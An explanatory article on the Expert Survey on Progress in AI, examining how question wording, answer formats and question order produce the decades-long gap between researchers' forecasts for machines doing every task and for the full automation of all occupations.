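# How question wording and media retelling distort expert forecasts of AI progress

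## How are experts asked when AI will outperform people?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring questionnaire that asks artificial intelligence (AI) researchers to estimate when machines will reach a series of milestones, from folding laundry to outperforming people at everything. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run it since 2016, with Katja Grace as lead. The paper on the first edition was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and writers at *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and *Politico* have cited the 2022 edition. Readers often see the results as a single year. In the 2023 edition, that year was 2047 for a question about tasks and 2116 for a question about occupations, so the wording of the questions and the format of the answers matter a good deal.

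### Who answers

AI Impacts takes the previous year's author lists from leading AI venues, looks for each person's email address, and writes to them individually. For the first edition, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed authors from NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In 2022 the team went back to the same conferences but wrote to only half of the authors. The other half were randomly assigned to a different survey running at the time (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and invited everyone it could reach.

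| Edition | Invited authors | Contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% |

A "response" here means that the person answered at least one question. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022. The survey grew nearly fourfold between those two editions, but the growth by itself probably had little effect on the forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found that authors from the four new venues held much the same opinions as authors from the original two.

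Response rates of 15 to 21% are a worry if respondents think differently from non-respondents. AI Impacts tries to limit the problem by keeping the invitation vague (in 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress") and by paying respondents. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which the team offered a reward to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50. The team also looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. Authors working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. Most such traits had no significant link with the forecasts, but region did. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates answered somewhat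 less often and expected human-level machines about 11 years sooner, which would make the published dates slightly too late for the field as a whole.

The respondents are experts in AI, but few are practised forecasters. Only 7.6% of those surveyed in 2023 had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would reach human level. Many of the others presumably worked out an answer during the survey, which took a median of about 16 minutes, so the wording of the questions could influence their answers.

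Grace ran a fourth edition in 2024, but the *FAQ* listed its results as forthcoming. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 edition as the latest large expert survey.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, repeatedly surveys experts, "superforecasters" and members of the public about AI. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

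### Tasks and occupations

ESPAI contains two questions about when machines will outperform people at all kinds of work. The task question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), and the occupation question is about "full automation of labor" (FAOL). The wording below comes from AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire, and the 2023 definitions were the same.

| | Task question (HLMI) | Occupation question (FAOL) |
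|---|---|---|
| Condition | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | "all occupations are fully automatable": "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", and do so "better and more cheaply than human workers" |
| Exception | Ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a juror | The same, for aspects of occupations |
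| Instruction | "Think feasibility, not adoption." | "Think feasibility, not adoption." |
| Stated assumption | "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" | None |
| Preceding questions | None about particular jobs | Dates for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, then for a job the respondent expects to be among the last to go |
| Answers analysed in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |

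The instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption is easy to skip, but it changes the meaning of the definition that precedes it. Feasibility means that machines could be built to do the work, and adoption means that people use them for it. Suppose a machine could run a pharmacy counter better and more cheaply than a pharmacist, but pharmacies kept hiring pharmacists out of habit or because the law required it. Under ESPAI's definition, the pharmacist's job would already count as fully automatable. Because the definition includes cost but not deployment, both milestones could in principle be reached while most people still had jobs.

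*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* wrongly describes the occupation estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The questionnaire tells respondents to leave deployment out. The mistake is understandable, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy, and some respondents may have read it that way too.

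### Years and probabilities

There are also two answer formats, and AI Impacts uses both for each question. In the fixed-probabilities format the respondent sees a probability and fills in a number of years. In the fixed-years format the respondent sees a number of years and fills in a probability. For the task question the items look like this:

- Fixed probabilities: "How many years until you expect" a 10% probability of HLMI existing? And a 50% probability? And 90%?
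- Fixed years: "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10 years? How likely in 20, and how likely in 40?

(The occupation question has 50 years in place of 40. The mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier edition, and the team kept it so that results would stay comparable.)

Either way the respondent ends up supplying three pairs, each made of a year and a probability. Take an invented researcher who answers in 2023 and gets the fixed-probabilities format. She writes 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 60 years for 90%. On a graph with calendar years along the bottom and probability up the side, her answers are three points: 10% at 2028, 50% at 2043 and 90% at 2083. They lie on what statisticians call a cumulative distribution function, or cumulative probability curve. If T is the unknown year in which the milestone arrives, the height of the curve at year t is

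F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. Had the same researcher received the fixed-years format, she might have written 20% for 10 years, 50% for 20 years and 80% for 40 years. Those are points at 2033, 2043 and 2063, and they fit on the same curve as her other three. One format asks for the date that belongs to a given height and the other for the height that belongs to a given date. A person with a settled belief about T could fill in both without contradiction, which is why Grace and colleagues called the formats "logically equivalent" in 2017, apart from the different points they pick out. They added that their respondents did not treat them that way.

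A cumulative curve can flatten but never fall, because a milestone that has arrived by 2033 has also arrived by 2043. In 2023 the team threw out answers from about 200 people whose probabilities nonetheless fell for later years. It also dropped some sets of three probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, where the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Those respondents apparently divided 100% among the dates, as if each number covered a separate period.

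### What "a 50% chance by 2047" means

To get one forecast from many respondents, analysts draw a smooth curve through each person's three points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve choices. ESPAI's published forecast is the plain average of the individual curves. For the task question in 2023, that average reached 50% in 2047.

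The averaged curve gives even odds by 2047. The other half of the probability lies later, and some of it may lie at "never", an answer that respondents could give and that the team kept by entering it as 100 million years. The 2047 figure is a median, so it doesn't identify the single most likely year. The same curve reaches 10% in 2027, which a reader who plans around the 50% point alone would miss.

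An average forecast of 50% by 2047 also doesn't mean that half of the researchers expect the milestone by then. If one of four respondents puts the chance at 95% and the other three put it at 35% each, the average is 50%, but only one of them thinks arrival by that date is more likely than not. Real respondents disagreed widely too. The published graph shows a narrower band of uncertainty around the 2023 curve than around the 2022 curve, but Grace and colleagues warn against reading this as growing consensus. They explain that the band shrank because more people answered, which made the estimate of the average more precise, and not because the answers had converged.

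The questionnaire's conditions also apply to the number. A fuller statement, though long for a headline, would be that the AI authors who answered gave, on average, a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continues without major disruption.

### Who sees which wording

To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gives each respondent a random subset of the questions, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. It also randomly assigns half of the respondents to the fixed-years format and half to the fixed-probabilities format. Respondents keep the same format throughout to avoid confusion. In 2023, the task question received 875 answers in the fixed-probabilities format and 837 in the fixed-years format.

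A separate random draw assigns each researcher either the task question or the occupation question, so the dates 2047 and 2116 come from different people. No individual researcher said that machines would master all tasks in 2047 and all jobs seven decades later, and we can't tell from the survey how many would say so if asked both questions.

Splitting the sample gives up that information in exchange for a clean comparison. If people chose their own question, or if one question went to professors and the other to engineers, a gap in the answers might reflect differences between the people. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, and with hundreds of people in each, chance rarely produces a gap of decades. Differences in the answers to such a split-sample experiment can therefore be traced to what each group read. However, people are assigned to a whole block of questions,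 and the table above shows that the two blocks differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation". The experiment can therefore show that the block made the difference, but not which part of it did.

Separate groups of experts can give logically inconsistent answers. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, one random group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another gave the probability that this would happen because people failed to control advanced AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, but its median was 10% and the broader question's was 5%. AI Impacts suggested that the cause was either noise, since only about 150 people had answered each version, or the tendency to find a more detailed story more believable. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the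 broader question and 661 answered the narrower one, and the medians were again 5% and 10%, so noise is the less likely explanation.

### When a gap is a framing effect

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by rewording a question without changing what it asks about. Randomly assigning respondents to one of two wordings can show that the wording caused the change, but not that both wordings ask about the same thing. That depends on what the wordings mean, so adding respondents won't settle it.

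Sometimes two wordings describe different events. Grace's team adapted its definition of HLMI for the 2016 survey from one by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The 2016 version requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That standard is harder to meet, so a consistent researcher should give it a later date. The two answer formats, by contrast, concern the same event and the same curve, so if the format alone changes the curve, that is by definition a framing effect.

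It is less clear whether the task and occupation questions describe the same milestone. Their writers seem to have thought so, since the 2022 questionnaire labels the occupation block "HLMI via jobs" and its definition refers to the work of an occupation as "the task". There is a good argument that the two are very nearly the same. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. On that reading, full automation of labor can't come after high-level machine intelligence, and the occupation curve should be at least as high as the task curve in every year. In all three editions it was far lower, with its 50% point more than sixty years later.

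So the gap can't be explained simply by saying that the questions describe different events, because on the most natural reading that difference should push the dates the other way. Defending the gap as real requires saying what an occupation contains besides its tasks, or showing that respondents understood one of the questions in an unintended way. Grace and colleagues write that the gap would seem to be a framing effect if the two milestones are the same event, but that respondents may see a looser connection between them, or another difference between the question blocks may have caused the gap.

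## How far apart are forecasts for tasks and for occupations?

The table shows when the averaged curves for the two questions reach 10% and 50% in each edition of ESPAI. The numbers come from Grace and colleagues' October 2025 journal article, which covers the series up to 2023.

| Edition | Tasks, 10% | Tasks, 50% | Occupations, 10% | Occupations, 50% | Gap at 50% | Answers (tasks, occupations) |
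|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 or 2138 | 75 or 77 years | 259, 97 (before cleaning) |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years | 461, 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years | 1,714, 774 |

The article gives the 2016 occupation date as 2136 in its main text and 2138 in its appendix, probably because the original paper on that edition, by Grace and colleagues, puts the wait at 122 years in the body but rounds it to 120 in the abstract. AI Impacts first published the 2022 task date as 2059, and small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060, according to the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues. When Adamczewski re-ran the published method on the 2023 answers, he again got 2047 for tasks but got 2110 for occupations, six years earlier than the official 2116. The last digit of 2116 therefore doesn't mean much, but all of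 these revisions are far smaller than the gap between the task and occupation dates.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the probability chosen. In the 2023 survey, the curves for tasks and occupations reached 10% only a decade apart. In Adamczewski's re-run, the task curve reached 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, while the occupation curve reached them in 2051 and 2843. The two forecasts therefore roughly agree for a planner worried about early surprises, but are seven centuries apart for one who wants to be fairly sure. The year 2843 comes from averaging curves fitted to researchers' answers, and isn't a date they had in mind. A sizeable minority of the curves stay low for hundreds of years, which holds the average down long after most of the others have approached 100%.

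In 2016 the choice of question mattered more than where a researcher had studied. Grace and colleagues found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to master all tasks in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. For all occupations, the same two regions gave 104 and 169 years. The regional difference on the task question was therefore 44 years, but switching from tasks to occupations added 74 years in Asia and 95 in North America. (These regional occupation figures are rough, since only 97 people answered that question in the whole survey.)

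### The answers before any curve fitting

The next table gives the median (middle) answer that people typed in for each item, so readers can check whether the curve fitting created the gap. The 2016 figures come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and the 2023 figures from Adamczewski.

| Item | Tasks, 2016 | Occupations, 2016 | Tasks, 2023 | Occupations, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
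| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 30% | 3% | 50% | 10% |

In every row of the table, researchers were more sceptical about machines mastering all occupations than about machines mastering all tasks. In 2023, the median researcher asked about tasks gave a 30% chance of this happening within 20 years, while the median researcher asked about occupations gave 2%. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the groups answered 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. In the bottom row, the occupation group was looking ten years further ahead than the task group, which should have raised its probabilities,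 but its median was still only a fifth as high.

Whether the gap between the task and occupation forecasts shrank from 2016 to 2023 depends on how it is measured. The median number of years until a 50% chance fell by 20 for both, so the forecasts stayed 50 years apart. The ratio between the probabilities at 20 years shrank. AI Impacts drew attention to the thousandfold difference between 10% and 0.01% in 2016, and by 2023 the ratio was 15. But in percentage points, the same gap almost tripled, from 10 to 28. The thousandfold figure is somewhat doubtful because it depends on the median answer of roughly 50 people, many of whom were choosing between zero and a number very close to it.

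The two groups' answers overlap, but a typical answer to the task question was unusually bullish in the occupation group. In the 2023 task group, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years. In the occupation group, 20 years was the 15th-percentile answer, so about 85% of that group gave the same wait or a longer one. The probabilities follow the same pattern. A 30% chance within 20 years was the median answer for tasks and the 85th-percentile answer for occupations.

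People who answered "never" can't account for much of the gap, because there were few of them and the size of the largest answers doesn't affect a median. The mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor was about 784,000 years. Each "never" counted as 100 million years, so fewer than 1% of that group can have given that answer, since 1% would have raised the mean to at least a million years.

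### Why the two dates should nearly coincide

The claim that occupations can't come after tasks rests on a broad reading of "task". According to the LessWrong post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Grace meant the word to be very general, so that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Every occupation is either a single complicated task or a set of tasks.
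2. The words "every task" in the task question cover all of them.
3. If machines can do each task in a set better and more cheaply than people, they can do the whole set better and more cheaply.
4. Therefore, by the year in which machines can do every task, they can also do every occupation.

Write T(tasks) and T(occupations) for the two unknown years. Then T(occupations) ≤ T(tasks), whatever the future turns out to be like, and a consistent researcher's probabilities should satisfy, for every year t,

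P(T(occupations) ≤ t) ≥ P(T(tasks) ≤ t).

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the same should hold for the two groups' averages, apart from chance and any effect of the task question's extra assumption that science continues undisturbed.

The argument so far shows only that occupations can't come later than tasks. They could still come much earlier. The dates nearly coincide only if few tasks remain once machines can do every occupation. That is plausible, since the task question compares machines with "human workers" and most of what workers do belongs to some occupation. There could be exceptions. A machine might run a bakery better and more cheaply than any baker and still be worse at icing cakes, so the occupation would be automatable before one of its tasks. But such exceptions would put the task date after the occupation date, and the survey found the reverse.

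Sources disagree somewhat about how strictly the conclusion holds. AI Impacts wrote in 2016 that high-level machine intelligence is "logically required" to come after full automation of labor. Adamczewski says more loosely that the two questions should in principle get the same prediction.

The argument depends on the premise that an occupation consists only of tasks. A hotel's night manager, for example, checks in late guests, balances the day's accounts and finds a plumber when a pipe bursts. Someone could accept that machines will do each of these things well and still doubt that a machine could manage the hotel, because the manager also has to notice which problem comes first and keep track of everything until morning. If "task" has the broad meaning that Grace intended, this objection fails, because managing the hotel overnight is itself a task. But if respondents took the word to mean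 a short, well-specified piece of work, step 3 is open to doubt and the occupation date could reasonably be later. Even then, it's hard to see why machines that could do every part of every job would need another half-century or more to combine those abilities.

Other answers in the surveys break the same rule. In 2016 the median forecast for a 50% chance of automating the occupation of AI researcher was 50 years, ten years longer than the median for all tasks. In 2023 the averaged forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years, according to the preprint, compared with 24 years for all tasks. That comparison is looser, because the mathematics question had its own definition of feasibility and a machine could arguably outperform human workers without solving a problem that none of them had solved.

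A third case comes from within the occupation group, whose members estimated when one of the last occupations would be automated just before they estimated when all occupations would be. No occupation can be automated after all of them have been, yet in 2016 the median wait for a 50% chance was 100 years for the late occupation and 90 years for full automation of labor. If each person had been consistent, the first median would have been no higher than the second. With so few respondents, a handful of skipped or discarded answers might have caused the reversal. But the same group answered both questions, so the reversal can't be due to differences between groups, as the gap between tasks and occupations could be in principle.

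### Changes between editions

Whether researchers now seem to expect advanced AI sooner than they used to also depends on which question they were asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the task date barely moved, from 2061 to 2060, while the occupation date moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164 (or 26 years, starting from 2138). Researchers asked about occupations seemed to have become a good deal more sceptical, but chance may explain part of the shift in their forecasts, because the two occupation dates are based on only 97 and 202 answers.

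AI Impacts published its first results in August 2022, in the blog post *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, before it had analysed the occupation answers. It described the omission as biased and warned that the task figure would probably be low compared with an overall estimate. It also wrote that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. This was true of the waiting time, which had dropped from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were just the time that had passed since 2016. The forecast date had moved by only two years, or by one after later corrections.

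In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts described this as a drop of one to five decades in the expected time to human-level performance, a range that comes almost entirely from the choice of question. Forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay, moved earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later.

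The difference between the 13-year and 48-year shifts looks less strange when each is compared with the original wait. In 2022 researchers put the 50% point 38 years away for tasks and 142 years away for occupations. In 2023 they put it 24 and 93 years away, so the task wait shrank by 37% and the occupation wait by 35%. It is as if both groups had cut their estimates by about a third, which took more years off the occupation estimate because it was much longer. The earlier period doesn't fit this pattern, since the task wait shortened by about 16% between 2016 and 2022 while the occupation wait lengthened by about the same percentage.

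Grace and colleagues tested whether the falls between 2022 and 2023 were larger than chance would produce. They used only answers in the fixed-probabilities format and compared trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the most extreme answers at both ends. The wait for a 50% chance had shortened by 12.5 years for tasks (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) and by 37.5 years for occupations (13 to 62). Both falls are statistically significant, but the interval for occupations is so wide that the true fall could have been about the same as for tasks or several times larger.

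The same test shows that most of the change in the occupation forecast came from jobs that people had placed far in the future, where there was plenty of room to move. The expected wait for machines that could do an AI researcher's job shortened by about 22 years, and the wait for the occupation that each respondent had picked as one of the last to be automated shortened by 32. The change was 6 years for surgeons, 3.5 for retail salespeople, and essentially zero for truck drivers.

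The 50% dates for both tasks and occupations were earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey, but the 10% dates were later, moving from 2025 to 2027 for tasks and from 2036 to 2037 for occupations. The claim that researchers expect human-level AI sooner than they did in 2016 is therefore true of the 50% dates but false of the 10% dates, for both questions. Even though the 10% date for tasks moved later, the wait until that date fell from 9 years to 4, because seven years had passed without the milestone arriving.

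### A date from researchers' own fields

ESPAI includes another way to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, which doesn't require respondents to name a date. They say which area of AI they have worked in longest and for how many years, then estimate how much of the distance to human-level ability in that area the field has covered in that time. AI Impacts borrowed this method from the economist Robin Hanson, who had found that it gave much longer timelines than direct questions did.

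If someone has worked in an area for t years and thinks it has come a fraction f of the way, then at a constant pace the total time is t/f years, with t/f − t years remaining. For a researcher who has spent 6 years on speech recognition and thinks the field has come 30% of the way, the total is 20 years, with 14 remaining.

Grace and colleagues report that the indirect method's median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the task question and far from the 93 years from the occupation question. Contrary to Hanson's experience, the indirect method gave the shortest wait of the three. Even 19 years may be too long, because the method assumes a constant pace, which is probably too slow. Of the 2023 respondents, 60% said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. The article's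 appendix also gives the calculation as time divided by fraction, which yields the total time, including the years already worked. If the team did not subtract those years, the remaining wait would be shorter still.

This comparison supports the task date less strongly than it appears to. The 19 years is the point by which half of the respondents' own areas would reach human level, and no particular share of areas has to get there before machines can do everything. Some areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and a machine could master every task while most methods remained far from human level. Grace and colleagues claim only that it would be surprising if most researchers saw their own field reaching human level very much earlier or later than AI as a whole.

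The task question's wording also makes it easier to agree with. AI Impacts' 2016 version asks about "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". That standard leaves out cost and doesn't require machines to be better than people. More importantly, it covers only tasks, so a researcher who expects speech recognition to match human listeners in 19 years has given no opinion on when a machine could do the whole of a court reporter's job.

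## Why do the two questions get such different answers?

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts". In their 2025 article, they mention three possibilities. The two milestones may be less closely connected, the task question assumes that science continues undisturbed, and respondents answer questions about particular jobs before the one about full automation. Their January 2024 preprint also gave two explanations that the article leaves out, both based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may think of physical work only when they read about occupations, or they may estimate when machines will be adopted, although the instructions ask about feasibility.

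The headline dates aren't enough to choose between these explanations, but dates for single jobs and narrower tasks can help, because each explanation implies something about them. The table lists some of the 2023 milestones in order. The exact waits come from the two papers, and a chart in the journal article shows where the four jobs fall among them.

| Milestone | Wait until a 50% chance, from 2023 |
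|---|---|
| Retail salesperson's job | 12 years or less |
| Truck driver's job | About 12 years |
| Installing the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 years |
| Running a machine learning study and writing a publishable paper | 19 years |
| Every task | 24 years |
| Solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 years |
| Surgeon's job | More than 27 years |
| AI researcher's job | Longer than the surgeon's |
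| All occupations | 93 years |

The narrow tasks (wiring, the paper and the mathematics problem) were judged by a different standard from the jobs. They counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a suitable system within a year, even if it cost more than a human worker.

### Disruption to science

Someone dating all tasks can ignore wars, pandemics and bans on research. Someone dating all occupations has to allow for them, and should therefore give lower probabilities. It is possible to work out roughly how much disruption researchers would have to expect for this to explain the whole gap. Let d be the chance that a disruption blocks a milestone that would otherwise have arrived by a given year. If the two milestones coincide and nothing else separates the groups, then

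P(occupations) = (1 − d) × P(tasks, without disruption).

In the 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the average chance of reaching the milestone within 10 years was 18.3% for tasks and 6.0% for occupations, so d is about 67%. For 20 years the averages were 34.7% and 12.3%, so d is about 65%. To explain the gap this way, researchers would have to believe there is about a two-in-three chance that a disruption blocks the milestone in the first decade, and no added risk in the second.

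Their other answers don't suggest that they saw a two-in-three chance of a disruption that would block full automation. On average they put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster at 16%, though that is only one kind of disruption. The answers on truck drivers are better evidence. The occupation group expected machines to be able to do that job in about 12 years, and their question, like the one about full automation, didn't assume that science would continue undisturbed. A disruption that likely should have pushed that forecast back too. The missing assumption may explain a little of the gap, but hardly decades of it.

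### The questions that come first

The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire lists the four jobs in a single grid, so respondents could compare them as they filled it in. They then had to name one of the last occupations to be automated, whereas people who got the task question never had to think of the hardest case.

Psychologists have shown that bringing particular cases to mind can change an estimate a great deal. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches, including the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, and on average they assigned about 8 to "all other problems". Another group got the diagram without the three branches named above, so they should have counted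 those failures under "all other problems". Going by the first group's estimates, this should have raised the total for that branch to about 47, but it rose only to 14. People had largely failed to think of the missing causes, and experienced car mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) describes the same tendency in terms of "unpacking", where an event seems more probable when someone spells out its parts. In one of the paper's studies, people estimated that natural causes as a whole accounted for 58% of deaths. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates totaled 73%.

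Applying this to ESPAI is easier with the occupation question reversed. Full automation has *not* arrived by 2060 if there is still at least one occupation that machines can't do. That occupation could be surgeon, AI researcher or some other job, and the occupation block names the first two and asks the respondent to name another. Unpacking the possibilities in this way would make "at least one job is left" seem more probable, and so push forecasts of full automation later. The task question leaves the corresponding possibilities unlisted, like the missing branches of the fault tree.

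Anchoring could add to the effect. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. In ESPAI, the last number people write before dating full automation is their own date or probability for one of the last occupations. That number isn't arbitrary, because all occupations become automatable when the last one does. A thoughtful respondent should therefore give similar answers about that occupation and about full automation even without anchoring, so the similarity isn't evidence of anchoring.

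The order of questions can also change what people take a general question to be about. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and Communication*, asked American students how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the question about life came first (a correlation of −0.12). The correlation was 0.66 when the question about dating came first, apparently because students who had just thought about dating judged their whole lives by it.

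AI researchers may not respond to such cues as strongly as students do. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case, in which Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether they were shown the odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues suspect that technical training may protect AI researchers somewhat. ESPAI also contains a small experiment. Before asking 1,329 people how much society should prioritise AI safety research, the team gave half of them an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models. The two halves' answers didn't differ detectably, but the extra example was just one more on a list of four, and the question wasn't about dates.

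AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the survey between 2022 and 2023, but in both years everyone dated the separate jobs before dating full automation. Without a group that skipped the separate jobs, we can't tell how much dating them first affected the answers. There is a hint in the 2016 medians, which put automation of the AI researcher's job ten years after automation of all tasks and forty years before automation of all occupations. Respondents dated that job before they had to think of a last occupation, so trying to think of one can't explain the first ten years of the gap, but it could explain much of the other forty.

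### Adoption and physical work

If people in the occupation group were predicting when machines would be adopted, they should have given the latest dates to jobs where law, custom or customers would keep machines out. Surgery fits this pattern, since regulators and patients would presumably be slow to accept a machine. But AI research got the latest date of the four jobs, even though AI companies need no licence to replace their own researchers and would have every reason to do it quickly.

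The last occupations that people wrote in tell a similar story. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into the job families of O*NET, an American database of occupations. These were the five most common:

| Job family | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

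None of the top five families includes lawyers and judges, teachers, clergy or social workers. These occupations would probably have come up more often if respondents had been thinking about where society would insist on human beings. The instruction to ignore the advantages of being human may have discouraged such answers. But if it did, respondents were reading the instructions, so they are less likely to have overlooked "feasibility, not adoption". AI Impacts also repeated that reminder in the item on the last occupation, just before the question on full automation.

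Still, a respondent could correctly estimate when machines would be able to do each separate job, then start thinking about adoption instead when the phrase "full automation of labor" appeared. The answers on separate jobs can't rule that out. If it happened, those researchers expected society to keep employing people for decades in work that machines could do better and more cheaply.

The data fit the explanation based on physical work less well. If the task group thought only of mental work while the occupation group thought of both kinds, the extra decades would be the time needed to build good enough robots, and manual jobs should be automated last. But the occupation group expected truck drivers to be automated long before AI researchers, and the two most common families of occupations named as last to be automated consist mainly of desk and laboratory work. Researchers also expected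 a machine to be able to wire a house two years before it could produce a publishable machine learning paper. Those who named surgeons or other healthcare workers may well have worried about robotics, but robotics can't be the main reason the occupation dates are so late if most of the occupations that people found hardest to automate involve little manual skill.

(The five families cover 312 answers from a group of about 774 people, so many of the write-in answers lie outside the published list. Some of those people could have named plumbers or electricians.)

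### What people take "every task" to mean

Being able to do "every" task is a higher bar than being able to do a typical one. Suppose ten difficult tasks each have a 90% chance of being feasible for machines by 2047, independently of the others. The chance that machines can do all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Someone who pictured a typical difficult task instead of taking "every" literally would therefore answer 90% rather than 35%. Real tasks aren't independent, because a breakthrough on one often helps with others, so the true difference would be smaller, but the chance of doing every task can't be higher than the chance of doing any one of them.

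If the task group was thinking of typical tasks, its date for every task should fall before the dates for some particular things that human workers do. Its estimate of 24 years is indeed shorter than the estimates for the surgeon's and the AI researcher's jobs, both of which also got later dates than any of the 39 narrow tasks in the survey. But the date for every task was later than the dates for 38 of the 39 narrow tasks, so people clearly didn't just picture an average one. They seem to have moved their estimate later to account for hard tasks, but not late enough to cover the hardest ones.

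The survey may have encouraged this. Most respondents in both groups also estimated when four of the 39 narrow tasks would be feasible, and researchers gave all but six of the 39 at least an even chance within ten years. If each person drew four tasks at random, about half of them would have seen none of the six hard ones. Anyone who treated their four tasks as typical of "every task" would have had rather easy examples in mind, whereas the occupation group's examples included surgeons and AI researchers.

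This explanation fits the answers better than the previous ones, but it relies on comparing different groups of people. The case for it would be considerably stronger if people who happened to be asked about a hard narrow task also gave later dates for every task.

### Earlier surveys with other thresholds

Other teams have asked about a share of tasks or about most professions, which gives some idea of how much the words "every" and "all" contribute to the gap. Their surveys predate the 2023 ESPAI and are useful here for their wording rather than as current forecasts.

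For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. They defined human tasks as the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do, and explained that jobs consist of these tasks. AI might therefore do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. Respondents' median estimates for a 50% chance were 10 years for AI to reach half of all human tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. They thus expected the step from 90% to 99% to take another 25 years, as long as reaching 90%. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 6 thought that AI systems would never reach 90%, and 15 thought they would never reach 99%.

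These answers show how much an estimate for "every task" might depend on whether people picture nearly all tasks or literally all of them. The same people also answered for each threshold, unlike in ESPAI's comparison. But the thresholds appeared in ascending order. Someone who has just written 25 years for 90% of tasks will naturally write a larger number for 99%, and their earlier answers could influence how much larger it is.

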